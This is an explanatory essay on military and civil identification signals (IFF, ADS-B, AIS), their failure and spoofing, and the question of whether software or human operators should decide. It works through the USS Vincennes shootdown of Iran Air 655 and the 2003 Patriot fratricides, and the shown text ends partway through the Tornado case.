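# Who should decide when identification signals may be forged, software or human operators

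## How aircraft and ships are identified, and how the signals fail or are forged

In air defence, air traffic control and coastal patrol, identification means deciding whether a distant object is, for example, an airliner, a friendly fighter, a fishing boat or a missile. Operators seldom see the object. They see a mark on a screen, and much of what they know about it comes from a radio signal that the object sends. Airliners, military aircraft and larger ships carry a transponder, a radio device that sends an identity and often a position, either unprompted or in reply to an interrogation signal. A transponder can break, its crew can set it incorrectly, an enemy can jam its signal, and someone else can imitate it.

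Human operators now share the work of identification with classifiers, which are programs that assign an object to a category such as friend, airliner or missile, using either fixed rules or a model that learned from examples. When the classifier and the operator disagree, one of them has to prevail, and it is far from obvious which one should. This problem is older than the worry about forgery. In most documented cases of a force shooting down the wrong aircraft, the signal was missing or misread rather than forged. Forgery adds another difficulty because the operator and the classifier may both work correctly but start from false evidence.

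### From a radar echo to an identity

Suppose a coastal radar picks up an echo where the operator expected none. The echo gives the object's direction and distance. The system builds a track from a series of echoes, which is its record of one detected object's position, motion and assigned identity. For now the identity is "unknown".

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical matters, studied fratricide, the killing of troops by their own side. The chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* divides an attack into detection, classification, the decision to fire and the firing itself. Classification involves a series of smaller questions. A tank crew that sees a shape in its thermal sight has to work out whether it is a rock or a vehicle, then whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is foreign or American, and whether it is allied or enemy. OTA found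 that mechanical malfunction alone explained very few incidents. In almost all of them, people wrongly chose to fire and the weapon went where they had aimed it.

The choice is based on three kinds of information: the tactical picture, meaning where friendly forces are or ought to be; specific evidence about this object; and the rules of engagement, the crew's prior instructions on how to treat an object it cannot identify. Correct information at any step can prevent the mistake. OTA cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide vanished if the forces had either perfect knowledge of the battlefield or perfect identification. So a bad signal need not lead to a fatal mistake if the operator has other information that contradicts it. If the coastal contact took off from a civil airport on schedule, the operator has a fair idea of what it is before anyone interrogates it.

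### Signals that the object sends

Identification friend or foe (IFF), the military system that interrogates a transponder, developed alongside radar. OTA's companion chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, describes British trials in 1937 in which a switch in a wire along the fuselage made an aircraft's radar echo pulse in a known pattern. The rotating rods that the US Navy tried on a destroyer's mast two years later worked, but any enemy could have copied them.

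In modern systems, the interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam. The interrogator sends a query, the transponder replies in all directions, and the system attaches the reply to the track in the beam. The type of query is called a mode. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Mode 3 is the same as the civil Mode A, and its reply is one of 4,096 codes. An air traffic controller assigns the code and the crew enters it in the cockpit. Mode C adds altitude from the aircraft's altimeter, because the usual ground radar cannot measure height. These replies last about 20 microseconds, during which a radio wave travels about six kilometres, so replies from two aircraft at nearly the same distance from the radar can overlap and become unreadable. Mode S avoids this by giving each aircraft a permanent number, so that the radar can interrogate them one at a time.

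A civil reply does not prove who sent it. The military addressed this with Mode 4, which American engineers began to develop in 1954. It encrypts the query, and a transponder answers only queries that pass the check. Its weakness was the handling of the keys. Crews loaded them from printed material with a mechanical device, and some Army air defence units in Europe complained to OTA's informants that this work stifled their training. Defense Daily (2019) reported that the code changed once a day, and that the National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO all required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. According to RTX, which manufactures the equipment, the American programme office stopped producing Mode 4 keys that month.

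Mode 5 encrypts both query and reply. It also gives the operator more information. The US Air Force's Materiel Command (AFMC) gives the example of a reply that identifies a distant friend as an F-15. Mode 5 includes a last query before weapons release, the "lethal interrogation", which draws a reply even from a transponder on standby. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) observed Mode 5 in June 2013, during a two-week exercise off the American east coast. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2014, records that many aircraft and radars could interrogate and answer one another. But the Navy's Aegis air defence system could not come online at the start because the published instructions for switching on its interrogator were wrong. Both Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation. Some command systems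 could not pass Mode 5 identities over the data link that the forces share because they had adopted different versions of the message standard. None of these faults was in the encryption, but each could have left an operator without a label for a friendly aircraft or ship. The services planned software to deal with them.

Civil aircraft report their identity and satellite-derived position through ADS-B, an unencrypted broadcast sent without any query. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) reports that aircraft send position and velocity twice a second and identity every five seconds, and that a receiver cannot tell an invented aircraft's messages from real ones from the radio link alone. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) notes that ADS-B has no challenge-and-response exchange that would let sender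 and receiver test each other. *CABBA* (2023) proposes a way to authenticate the sender and message that would let older receivers keep working, but still describes securing ADS-B under real operating constraints as an open problem.

Ships report their identity, position and course by AIS, an unencrypted broadcast designed in the 1980s to prevent collisions. It is now mandatory on ships of over 300 tonnes, and *Vessels Cybersecurity* (2020) lists accident investigation, search and rescue and the protection of marine infrastructure among its later uses. A ship under way reports every two to ten seconds and identifies itself only by its Maritime Mobile Service Identity, a number written into each message. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) states that nothing authenticates this number.

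### Identification without the object's help

If the coastal contact does not reply, the operator can still learn a good deal about it, most easily from its history. Long-range surveillance sometimes follows an aircraft from takeoff, and few people would dispute the label "enemy" for a fighter that left an enemy airfield. But the label is reliable only if the track is unbroken. The radar may lose the aircraft when it passes behind a mountain or close to another aircraft, and the operator then cannot be sure that the echo that appears afterwards comes from the same one.

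Radio and radar sets have characteristic frequencies and pulse shapes, so a listener can sometimes identify the equipment on board. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine also shift the frequency of a radar echo slightly, in a pattern peculiar to the engine. This pattern distinguishes fighters from transports fairly well, but not military transports from civil ones, since the two can have the same engine, as with the military C-17 and the civil Boeing 757. A radar with much shorter pulses could pick out the shape of the airframe. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond and is some 300 metres long, but resolving a wing or a tail takes a pulse of only a few nanoseconds, which is roughly a metre long. Even then, the system has to compare the echo with a catalogue that covers every likely aircraft from every angle, and different aircraft can look alike from some angles, as the Soviet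 Su-27 and the American F-14 did head-on.

Ships are somewhat easier to identify than aircraft. They are big and slow, which makes them easier to image by radar or infrared, and fewer countries own modern warships than modern aircraft.

Human sight is the oldest method, but OTA rated it poorly beyond short range and in the confusion of combat. All of these methods identify equipment, from which allegiance must be inferred. That inference was sound while NATO and the Warsaw Pact each flew their own aircraft. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and both Iraq and France flew the same French aircraft. On test ranges at that time, a few percent of the targets that such methods marked as hostile were friendly.

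| Signal | What the receiver can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civil codes (Modes A, C and S) | That a well-formed reply came from the direction of the track, and that the code matches a flight plan | That the crew entered the right code, that the altimeter is correct, and that the sender owns the number |
| Military Modes 4 and 5 | That the exchange fits the current secret key | That only friends hold the equipment and the key |
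| ADS-B | The format, and, within radar range, whether an echo lies at the reported position | The identity, and the position wherever no radar reaches |
| AIS | The same, with a ship's radar echo or a camera | The same |
| Flight profile | Speed, height and course, if the radar measures them | That the track has followed a single object throughout, and that the motion reveals the purpose |
| Radar signature | How closely the echo matches a stored pattern | That the catalogue holds this type at this angle, and that only one side flies it |
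| Radio emissions | Frequency and pulse shape | That the set belongs to the side that usually owns it |
| Sight and imagery | Shape and markings | That shape and markings match allegiance |

The military techniques in the table also need secrecy, because an enemy who learns which features of an echo a classifier uses can try to suppress or alter them. The choice of features therefore needs as much protection as a cryptographic key.

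### Five failures that look alike

When something is wrong with these signals, an operator sees an echo without a label, an echo with the wrong label, or a label where there is no echo. These three symptoms have at least five different causes.

If a transponder breaks, the crew switches it off, or battle damage cuts its power, radar still shows an echo but without a label, even though it comes from the same aircraft or ship as before.

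A crew can mistakenly give its aircraft a false label by entering one digit of the code wrongly or keeping the code from an earlier flight. In the encrypted modes, if a crew makes a similar mistake and leaves an expired key in the transponder, the transponder does not recognise the query or reply to it, so the aircraft looks the same as one with a broken transponder.

Jamming only drowns out the real signal, so labels go missing, as they do when a transponder fails. They usually disappear across an area, which suggests jamming because a dozen transponders seldom break in the same minute. Operators can't depend on this clue, however, because an attacker can also make a single aircraft disappear from the ADS-B channel. Military users told OTA that the IFF equipment in use in 1993 was easy to jam. Its planned successor, which the Pentagon had cancelled in 1990 largely because of its complexity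 and cost, was to structure replies so that operators would at least know when a transmission had arrived damaged.

Forging an identity is called spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. Someone broadcasts a number that belongs to another ship or aircraft, or to none. This may put a false label on a real radar echo or create a label with no echo. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* distinguishes two kinds of spoofing that need different tests. In the first, an unknown transmitter appears. In the second, a ship whose transmitter the shore station already knows claims to be a different known ship. A test for unknown transmitters would catch only the first. How well software detects either kind has to be measured, and it varies a great deal.

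The fifth failure is satellite-navigation spoofing, in which somebody transmits counterfeit satellite signals and the receiver on board computes a wrong position or time. AIS and ADS-B take their positions from satellite navigation, so a ship with a working transponder can broadcast its true name with a false position, which its crew may also believe. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) looks for such events in AIS traffic worldwide, partly by checking whether neighbouring ships show the same disturbance.

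Authenticating every broadcast with a cryptographic signature would expose most forged identities but not falsified positions, because the rightful sender would sign the false position in good faith. An independent measurement, such as a radar echo several miles from the ship's reported position, can expose that error. The right response also differs, because a forged name means that someone aboard or nearby intends to deceive, whereas a ship with a falsified position may need a warning that it is about to run aground.

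### Combat Tree, and what silence means

OTA calls it exploitation when an enemy gets information out of an IFF system, and spoofing when the enemy manages to appear friendly to it. IFF queries are encrypted to guard against exploitation. The best-known case is the American exploitation of enemy IFF during the Vietnam War.

The F-4 Phantom carried a radar-guided missile, the AIM-7 Sparrow, that could hit a target more than ten miles away. Harmer and Anderegg (2001) relate in *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* that crews over Vietnam soon gave up such shots because they could not tell whether the aircraft ahead was American. By 1972 a handful of Air Force F-4s had equipment nicknamed Combat Tree, which interrogated the beacons that North Vietnamese MiGs carried to show their position to their own ground controllers. A reply identified the aircraft as an enemy. If the crew was also certain that no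 friendly aircraft was in front of them, they could fire at a target they had not seen.

Firing at unseen aircraft remained risky because Air Force and Navy fighters came in from different directions on different radio frequencies, and plans changed in the air. On 29 July 1972, north-east of Hanoi, the lead F-4 of a flight called Cadillac used Combat Tree to pick out MiGs and closed on one group. Another pilot in the flight then reported that he had been hit, and in the confusion the target slid off the edge of the radar scope. While searching for it, the weapons officer unknowingly locked on to a different group. The pilot asked the controller, on a ship in the Gulf of Tonkin, whether this target was hostile, and the controller confirmed that it was. Cadillac 1 fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew never saw. The Air Force later concluded from a reconstruction that the target was a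 MiG, but the crew had identified one group with Combat Tree and fired at another, a mistake that a beacon cannot prevent.

Several pilots told OTA that they had turned off their IFF on entering enemy airspace over Vietnam because they feared that a query, hostile or friendly, would give them away. Others described doing so more recently around the Mediterranean. Friendly aircraft that turn off their IFF also stop answering queries from their own side.

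A missing reply means "unknown", not "enemy". A valid reply is positive evidence of a friend, since a stranger would find it hard to produce. Silence can come from an enemy, but also from a neutral with no military transponder, or from a friend who has a broken set, is using yesterday's key, is being jammed or is hiding. How much silence should count depends on who else is in the sky. OTA observed that where one side dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly.

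Someone must still decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft or ship. Rules of engagement guide that decision by balancing the risk of treating a harmless object as a threat (a false alarm) against the risk of treating a threat as harmless (a miss). A single attacker that reaches an aircraft carrier can put it out of action for a long time, so in wartime the US Navy assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show otherwise. Fighter crews defending a wide area, with more layers of defence behind them, assumed that an aircraft was not hostile unless there was evidence that it was. An aircraft that sent no identification signal could therefore be fired on in one place and not in another, even if neither crew had misread anything.

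Fear also changes how readily operators judge a target hostile. In records from the US Army's National Training Center, the rate of mistaken attacks on friends falls as the range shortens, but rises again at very short range, where a gunner can see best. According to OTA, this is because engagements that close occur only in a desperate melee. Air defence gunners in exercises were also much more ready to call an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. These findings favour software, which does not feel fear. But they favour it less than they seem to, because an engineer still has to decide how the program treats an unknown, and must weigh false alarms against misses in the same way.

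### Who has the authority

By now the coastal contact has a track, a flight profile and a label from the classifier, but it has not replied. There are four possible arrangements for acting on the label.

In the first case, the software's classification takes effect with no person involved. This is the purest form of override, which is any case in which the software's classification takes effect against the operator's judgement. Transponders, at the other end of the IFF exchange, routinely work this way when they reject invalid queries without the pilot's involvement. A weapon that fires by itself works on the same principle, though the matter is more serious.

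Software may instead act unless an operator vetoes it. The operator then has the final decision in principle, but how much control this gives depends on what other information he or she can consult and how much time there is, which in combat is often only seconds. An operator who sees only the data the software used has little basis for a veto, especially when that data comes from a forged signal.

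Under the third arrangement, the software defers to the operator, meaning that it advises but the operator's judgement stands. OTA described the airliners' collision-avoidance system, then just entering service, as one in which a computer calculates and recommends a manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. If rules require the pilot to obey every recommendation, the software in effect makes the decision, even though the pilot still flies the manoeuvre.

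The fourth lets the software block a human action but not start one. For example, a launcher could be locked from firing at a track with a valid friendly reply, and Mode 5's final query supplies the information the lock would need. Such a lock can prevent false alarms, and its only errors are misses, such as blocking fire at an enemy that uses captured equipment.

How accurate the software has to be depends on whether it adds a last check to existing procedures or replaces them. OTA gave the example of an identification system that is right 90 percent of the time, which would be adequate as a last check but disastrous as a replacement. It also matters which label, friend or foe, the software is allowed to act on. A question-and-answer system can only prove that a target is friendly, so there is a case for letting a valid reply stop a shot, but none for treating a missing reply as grounds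 to fire.

The decision may also rest with commanders rather than with operators or software. In the Gulf War, commanders kept Patriot batteries on permanent hold against aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's defended zones many times, but no ground battery shot one down. Patriot also played essentially no part in defence against enemy aircraft.

### Four combinations

When an operator can accept or reject the software's identification of an object, there are four possible outcomes. If the operator accepts a correct identification, the process succeeds and hardly anyone writes a report. If the operator rejects a correct identification, they introduce an error that the software would have avoided. If the operator accepts a wrong identification, they act on the software's error. If they reject a wrong identification, they prevent an accident, and again there may be little record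 of it.

Two of these combinations have well-known explanations in psychology. Automation bias is a tendency, over many decisions, to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject it more than is warranted. An operator who followed one wrong label may have acted reasonably if the software had been right the previous thousand times.

A classifier that receives a well-forged friendly reply and labels the sender "friend" has applied its rules correctly but is wrong about the object. For sorting cases, a label is right only if it matches the object. Whether the program misread a true signal or correctly read a false one matters a great deal for repairing the system or deciding whom to blame.

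Someone also has to find out what the object was. On the day Cadillac 1 fired its missiles, another F-4, Trigger 4, was shot down in the same battle. In the mid-1990s an Air Force Reserve colonel concluded that Cadillac 1 had "highly probably" shot it down. That would turn a success for long-range identification into a case of friendly fire, although both of Trigger 4's crew survived. The Air Force reopened the case in 2000 at the Trigger 4 pilot's request. Harmer and Anderegg's team traced 27 people, synchronised five cockpit tapes and concluded, nearly 29 years after the battle, that a MiG-21 had shot down Trigger 4. They never found the film from Cadillac 1's radar scope, which might have shown what Combat Tree had identified.

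## How the crew of USS Vincennes misidentified Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Writers on military AI sometimes cite the case as an example of humans overruling correct software, so it matters exactly what the software had shown the crew.

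The evidence is unusually good because Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, taped the airliner's flight and most of the buttons that the operators pressed. Aegis links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), or Fogarty report, also contains comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much some of the errors mattered.

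### What the crew expected

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft struck USS Stark by mistake, and afterwards commanders told their captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence officers warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Crews were also under a standing order to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

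On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were questioning merchant ships near the strait. At 06:15 UTC, the crew of Vincennes's helicopter reported that one group of gunboats had fired on them. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43. During the fight, Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The control tower had assigned it the civil code 6760, and its transponder sent that code until the missiles hit. Aegis detected the aircraft almost immediately, 47 nautical miles from the ship. An operator gave the track the label that the standing order required. The identification supervisor, who had to work out what each track was, checked the airline timetable. According to the timetable, flight 655 should already have left.

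At 06:49 the crew began sending warnings. About a minute later the supervisor announced that he had read a military code, Mode 2 code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used. Around the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks around the operators.

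At 06:51 the officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air defence told the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching, and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but said to warn the aircraft first. Another officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had picked up no radar emissions from it.

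The ranges and altitudes that Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was some 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the figures, began to report that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

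The warnings had little chance of working. Five went out on a military distress frequency, which could not reach an airliner. Vincennes's warnings on the civil distress frequency addressed an unknown aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot could not easily tell they were meant for him. Only the last warning, from the nearby frigate USS Sides, mentioned a transponder code. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was climbing after takeoff and talking to two sets of controllers, was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. Crowe called the failure to monitor it negligent.

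### A reply from the wrong aircraft

Vincennes had two ways of reading transponders. Aegis automatically interrogated every track in range once a minute, in both the military modes and the civil one, and stored each reply with its track. For flight 655 it stored the civil code 6760 and never a military Mode 2 code. The identification supervisor could also interrogate a target by hand on a separate unit, the remote control indicator, but the replies it showed did not always come from the target he had selected.

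An interrogator uses the time a reply takes to arrive to calculate the transponder's distance. The round trip to the airfield, 47 miles away, takes about 580 microseconds. The round trip to the airliner at 06:50, when it was 34 miles away, took about 420 microseconds. The operator sets a "range gate", a window of time in which the unit accepts replies, and replies that arrive outside it do not appear. On this unit the gate did not follow the selected aircraft, so the operator had to move it himself.

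According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft towards the ship, but the gate stayed on Bandar Abbas. The airliner was flying almost straight from the airfield to the ship, so an antenna pointed at the airliner also pointed at the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could therefore answer the query, and its code would appear while the supervisor was looking at the airliner's track. A transponder on the ground at that distance would normally be below the ship's horizon, but that day a layer of air near the sea surface was trapping radio waves and carrying them much further, an effect called ducting.

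Nobody established which aircraft had replied. Crist accepted that the ship had received the code once and called the ducting explanation plausible. If that explanation is correct, the signal was genuine, not forged, and the crew attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

The possibility of a false identity affected the outcome. The airliner was truthfully transmitting a civil code, but this did not reassure the crew, who had good reason to distrust such codes. American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft transmit them and fly along airline routes. Crowe argued that even if Rogers had known there was no Mode 2 reply, it would have meant little, because an attacker could send a civil code or none at all.

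### A descent that did not happen

The operators' memories of the aircraft's altitude differ from the tapes by thousands of feet.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

These altitude figures from three operators are too high early on and too low later, which turns a steady climb into a descent. Some of the low figures may be real readings assigned to the wrong time. Fogarty's team traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to about half a minute after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling through that height.

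The crew were right that the aircraft was accelerating. It sped up from 232 knots shortly after take-off to about 385, as airliners do when they climb. But the supervisor remembered 445 knots, and that figure went into the ship's report. Either speed was little help in telling an airliner from a fighter, since Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots.

Crowe's first public account wrongly described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, compared this account with Fogarty's findings. The airliner had stayed inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, a little over three miles from the centre line. Rogers thought this distance suspicious because the airliners he had watched kept close to the middle. His air-defence adviser's screen showed the corridor as a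 line with no width.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, and it offers this as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. It cites *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which makes the milder claim that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft and the crew did not seem to recognise the information. That paper cites a 2018 magazine article by Anthony Tingle.

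Nothing in the investigation's timeline shows Aegis classifying Flight 655's track as an airliner. An operator entered "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew later changed this to F-14. Aegis could assign some identities automatically, but the only such rule legible in the declassified report labeled tracks "assumed enemy" if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 knots or more. Censors removed parts of the section on automatic rules, so another rule may have existed. But Crowe wrote that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this still required human judgment.

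Aegis had correct data on the aircraft's civil code, climb, speed and position. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on these data alone, he "might not have engaged". That is a good reason to trust the ship's measurements over spoken reports, but it isn't evidence that a classifier identified the aircraft correctly. Nor could the crew have shown aversion to a classifier's advice, since they never received any. The label on the screen was wrong because the crew had entered "F-14" themselves, and Crist observed that the system then treated it as an authoritative identification. Anyone who trusted that label would have made the same mistake as the crew.

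A classifier might not have done better than the crew. Software programmed with the standing order as written would have labelled flight 655 "unknown assumed enemy" on take-off.

### Why the crew got it wrong

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously distort new information to fit it. On this account, the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14 after he heard about the military code, and then perceived the attack that an F-14 would make. They also cited stress and fixation on a task.

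This is plausible, but it is hard to test afterwards, and the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Crowe still called the altitude error the most puzzling of all and said the investigation had not satisfactorily explained it. Three other operators supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, although they may have got the idea from him.

Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude, or he may have swapped the two figures when he read them. In the last minute the aircraft was between 15 and 10 miles away and between 11,000 and 13,000 feet up. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" over a noisy circuit could easily have thought it was losing height.

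The display made such a slip harder to catch. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. To see the altitude, an officer had to look down at a small readout on his own console, and to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember the previous figure. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his screen and relied on his air-defence adviser, who had the altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. The adviser later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who were reporting. Crist rightly thought that a glance would have exposed the error, but this meant that the only safeguard was one busy officer's habit of checking the readout.

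Changes in who held which post had weakened another check. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced man took over the post whose holder normally coordinated the operators. The coordinator who reported the descent thought this man was weak and began to act as leader himself. A June 1992 master's thesis, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, sought an explanation in organisation and context, as an alternative to the usual emphasis on stress.

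Operators on USS Sides, about 18 miles away, misread a digit or two of the aircraft's civil code but still concluded that it was a regular Iranian airline flight. This suggests that the data were not simply too ambiguous. The operators recalled telling a senior officer, who did not remember it. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat. But he was not in a gunfight, and he reasoned partly that it would not pass close to his own ship, so comparing him with Rogers, the captain of Vincennes, is not quite fair.

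*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software helped cause the accident, alongside human error. It rejects the choice between man and machine that the press saw when Fogarty's findings leaked, as in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Fogarty found that Aegis worked as designed, but that does not refute the paper's argument, since the design itself may have been unsuitable. He acknowledged that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were made mainly for the open ocean, whereas more than a thousand airline flights a week crossed the Gulf.

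Most of the changes that followed concerned these weaknesses. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a range gate that followed the selected track. He also wanted crews to practise against drones flying like airliners. Crowe asked for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Crist promised to correct the order that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. Fogarty advised leaving the rules of engagement alone. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and had said that nobody would face discipline.

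### What a lock would have needed to know

In the last minute before the launch, Aegis rejected commands from an inexperienced officer who repeatedly pressed the wrong button. Each time, the system prompted him to select a weapon. The software could therefore refuse to fire until the steps were done in the correct order, but there is no sign that it checked whether the target's behaviour matched its label.

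A lock that blocked fire at aircraft with friendly military transponders would not have saved flight 655, because airliners don't carry that equipment. Blocking fire at any aircraft with a civil code would have saved it, but would also have protected any Iranian pilot who set a civil code before attacking.

A better lock would have looked for contradictions between what the crew believed and what Aegis had recorded. The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 because of a Mode 2 code, but Aegis had stored no such code for that track. They also believed it was descending, but the radar showed it climbing. The software therefore had the data to flag both errors, though doing so might not have saved the airliner. Without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unknown assumed enemy", and Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the mistaken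 belief about its descent was decisive, whereas Crist thought it might have been pivotal. I think Crist is right, since Rogers had already held his fire once for lack of evidence. But a warning could only have given Rogers a reason to wait. To prevent the launch, the lock would have needed a rule against firing at an unidentified aircraft that was climbing, and someone in the Navy would have had to accept the risk that such an aircraft would attack.

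To identify the airliner positively, the software would have needed data showing that the tower had just assigned code 6760 to flight 655. Vincennes had no live connection to the tower, and the timetable was not enough because the flight was late. A matching code would have been strong evidence when combined with the take-off and the climb along the route, though the code alone would not have been proof.

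All of this assumes that the radar picture is correct. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators said that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the system displayed the airliner's direction 107 degrees off. The operator mistook the airliner for an incoming threat, could not reach his command post and fired without permission. An officer on Vincennes could have corrected the mistake by looking at his console, but this operator's display was wrong. A lock using the same misaligned radar would have had the same false bearing, so it would have needed position data from an outside source, or a rule that prevented firing until the command post replied.

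## How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the wrong label came from software, not from the crew as it had on USS Vincennes. During the American-led invasion, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between these two losses, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it. There is no evidence that anyone forged a signal in any of the three events.

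A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van in which two operators watch identical displays. A battalion command post directs several batteries. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the traffic is heavier and easier to misidentify, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because such engagements are too fast and complex to carry out by hand.

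In 2003 the batteries' job was again to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. So a crew with no reason to shoot at an aircraft could still shoot at one if the software labelled it a missile.

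### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was 02:48 on 23 March local time but still 22 March in UTC, so accounts give both dates. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry into the loss. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

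The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

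The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The ground crew had checked its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, and the crew could follow the procedure for flying home with a failed transponder only if they knew theirs had failed.

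The battery's Mode 4 IFF interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The British Board counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 could have helped only if the Tornado's transponder was still able to send it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them the surrounding air traffic. The British Board thought that a wider view of that traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friend, even without a working IFF on the aircraft.

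Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British Board said about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gave less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, put the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. These figures may cover different intervals, since the last includes the missile's flight. In ten seconds an operator can do little more than accept or reject the classification, but a minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery.

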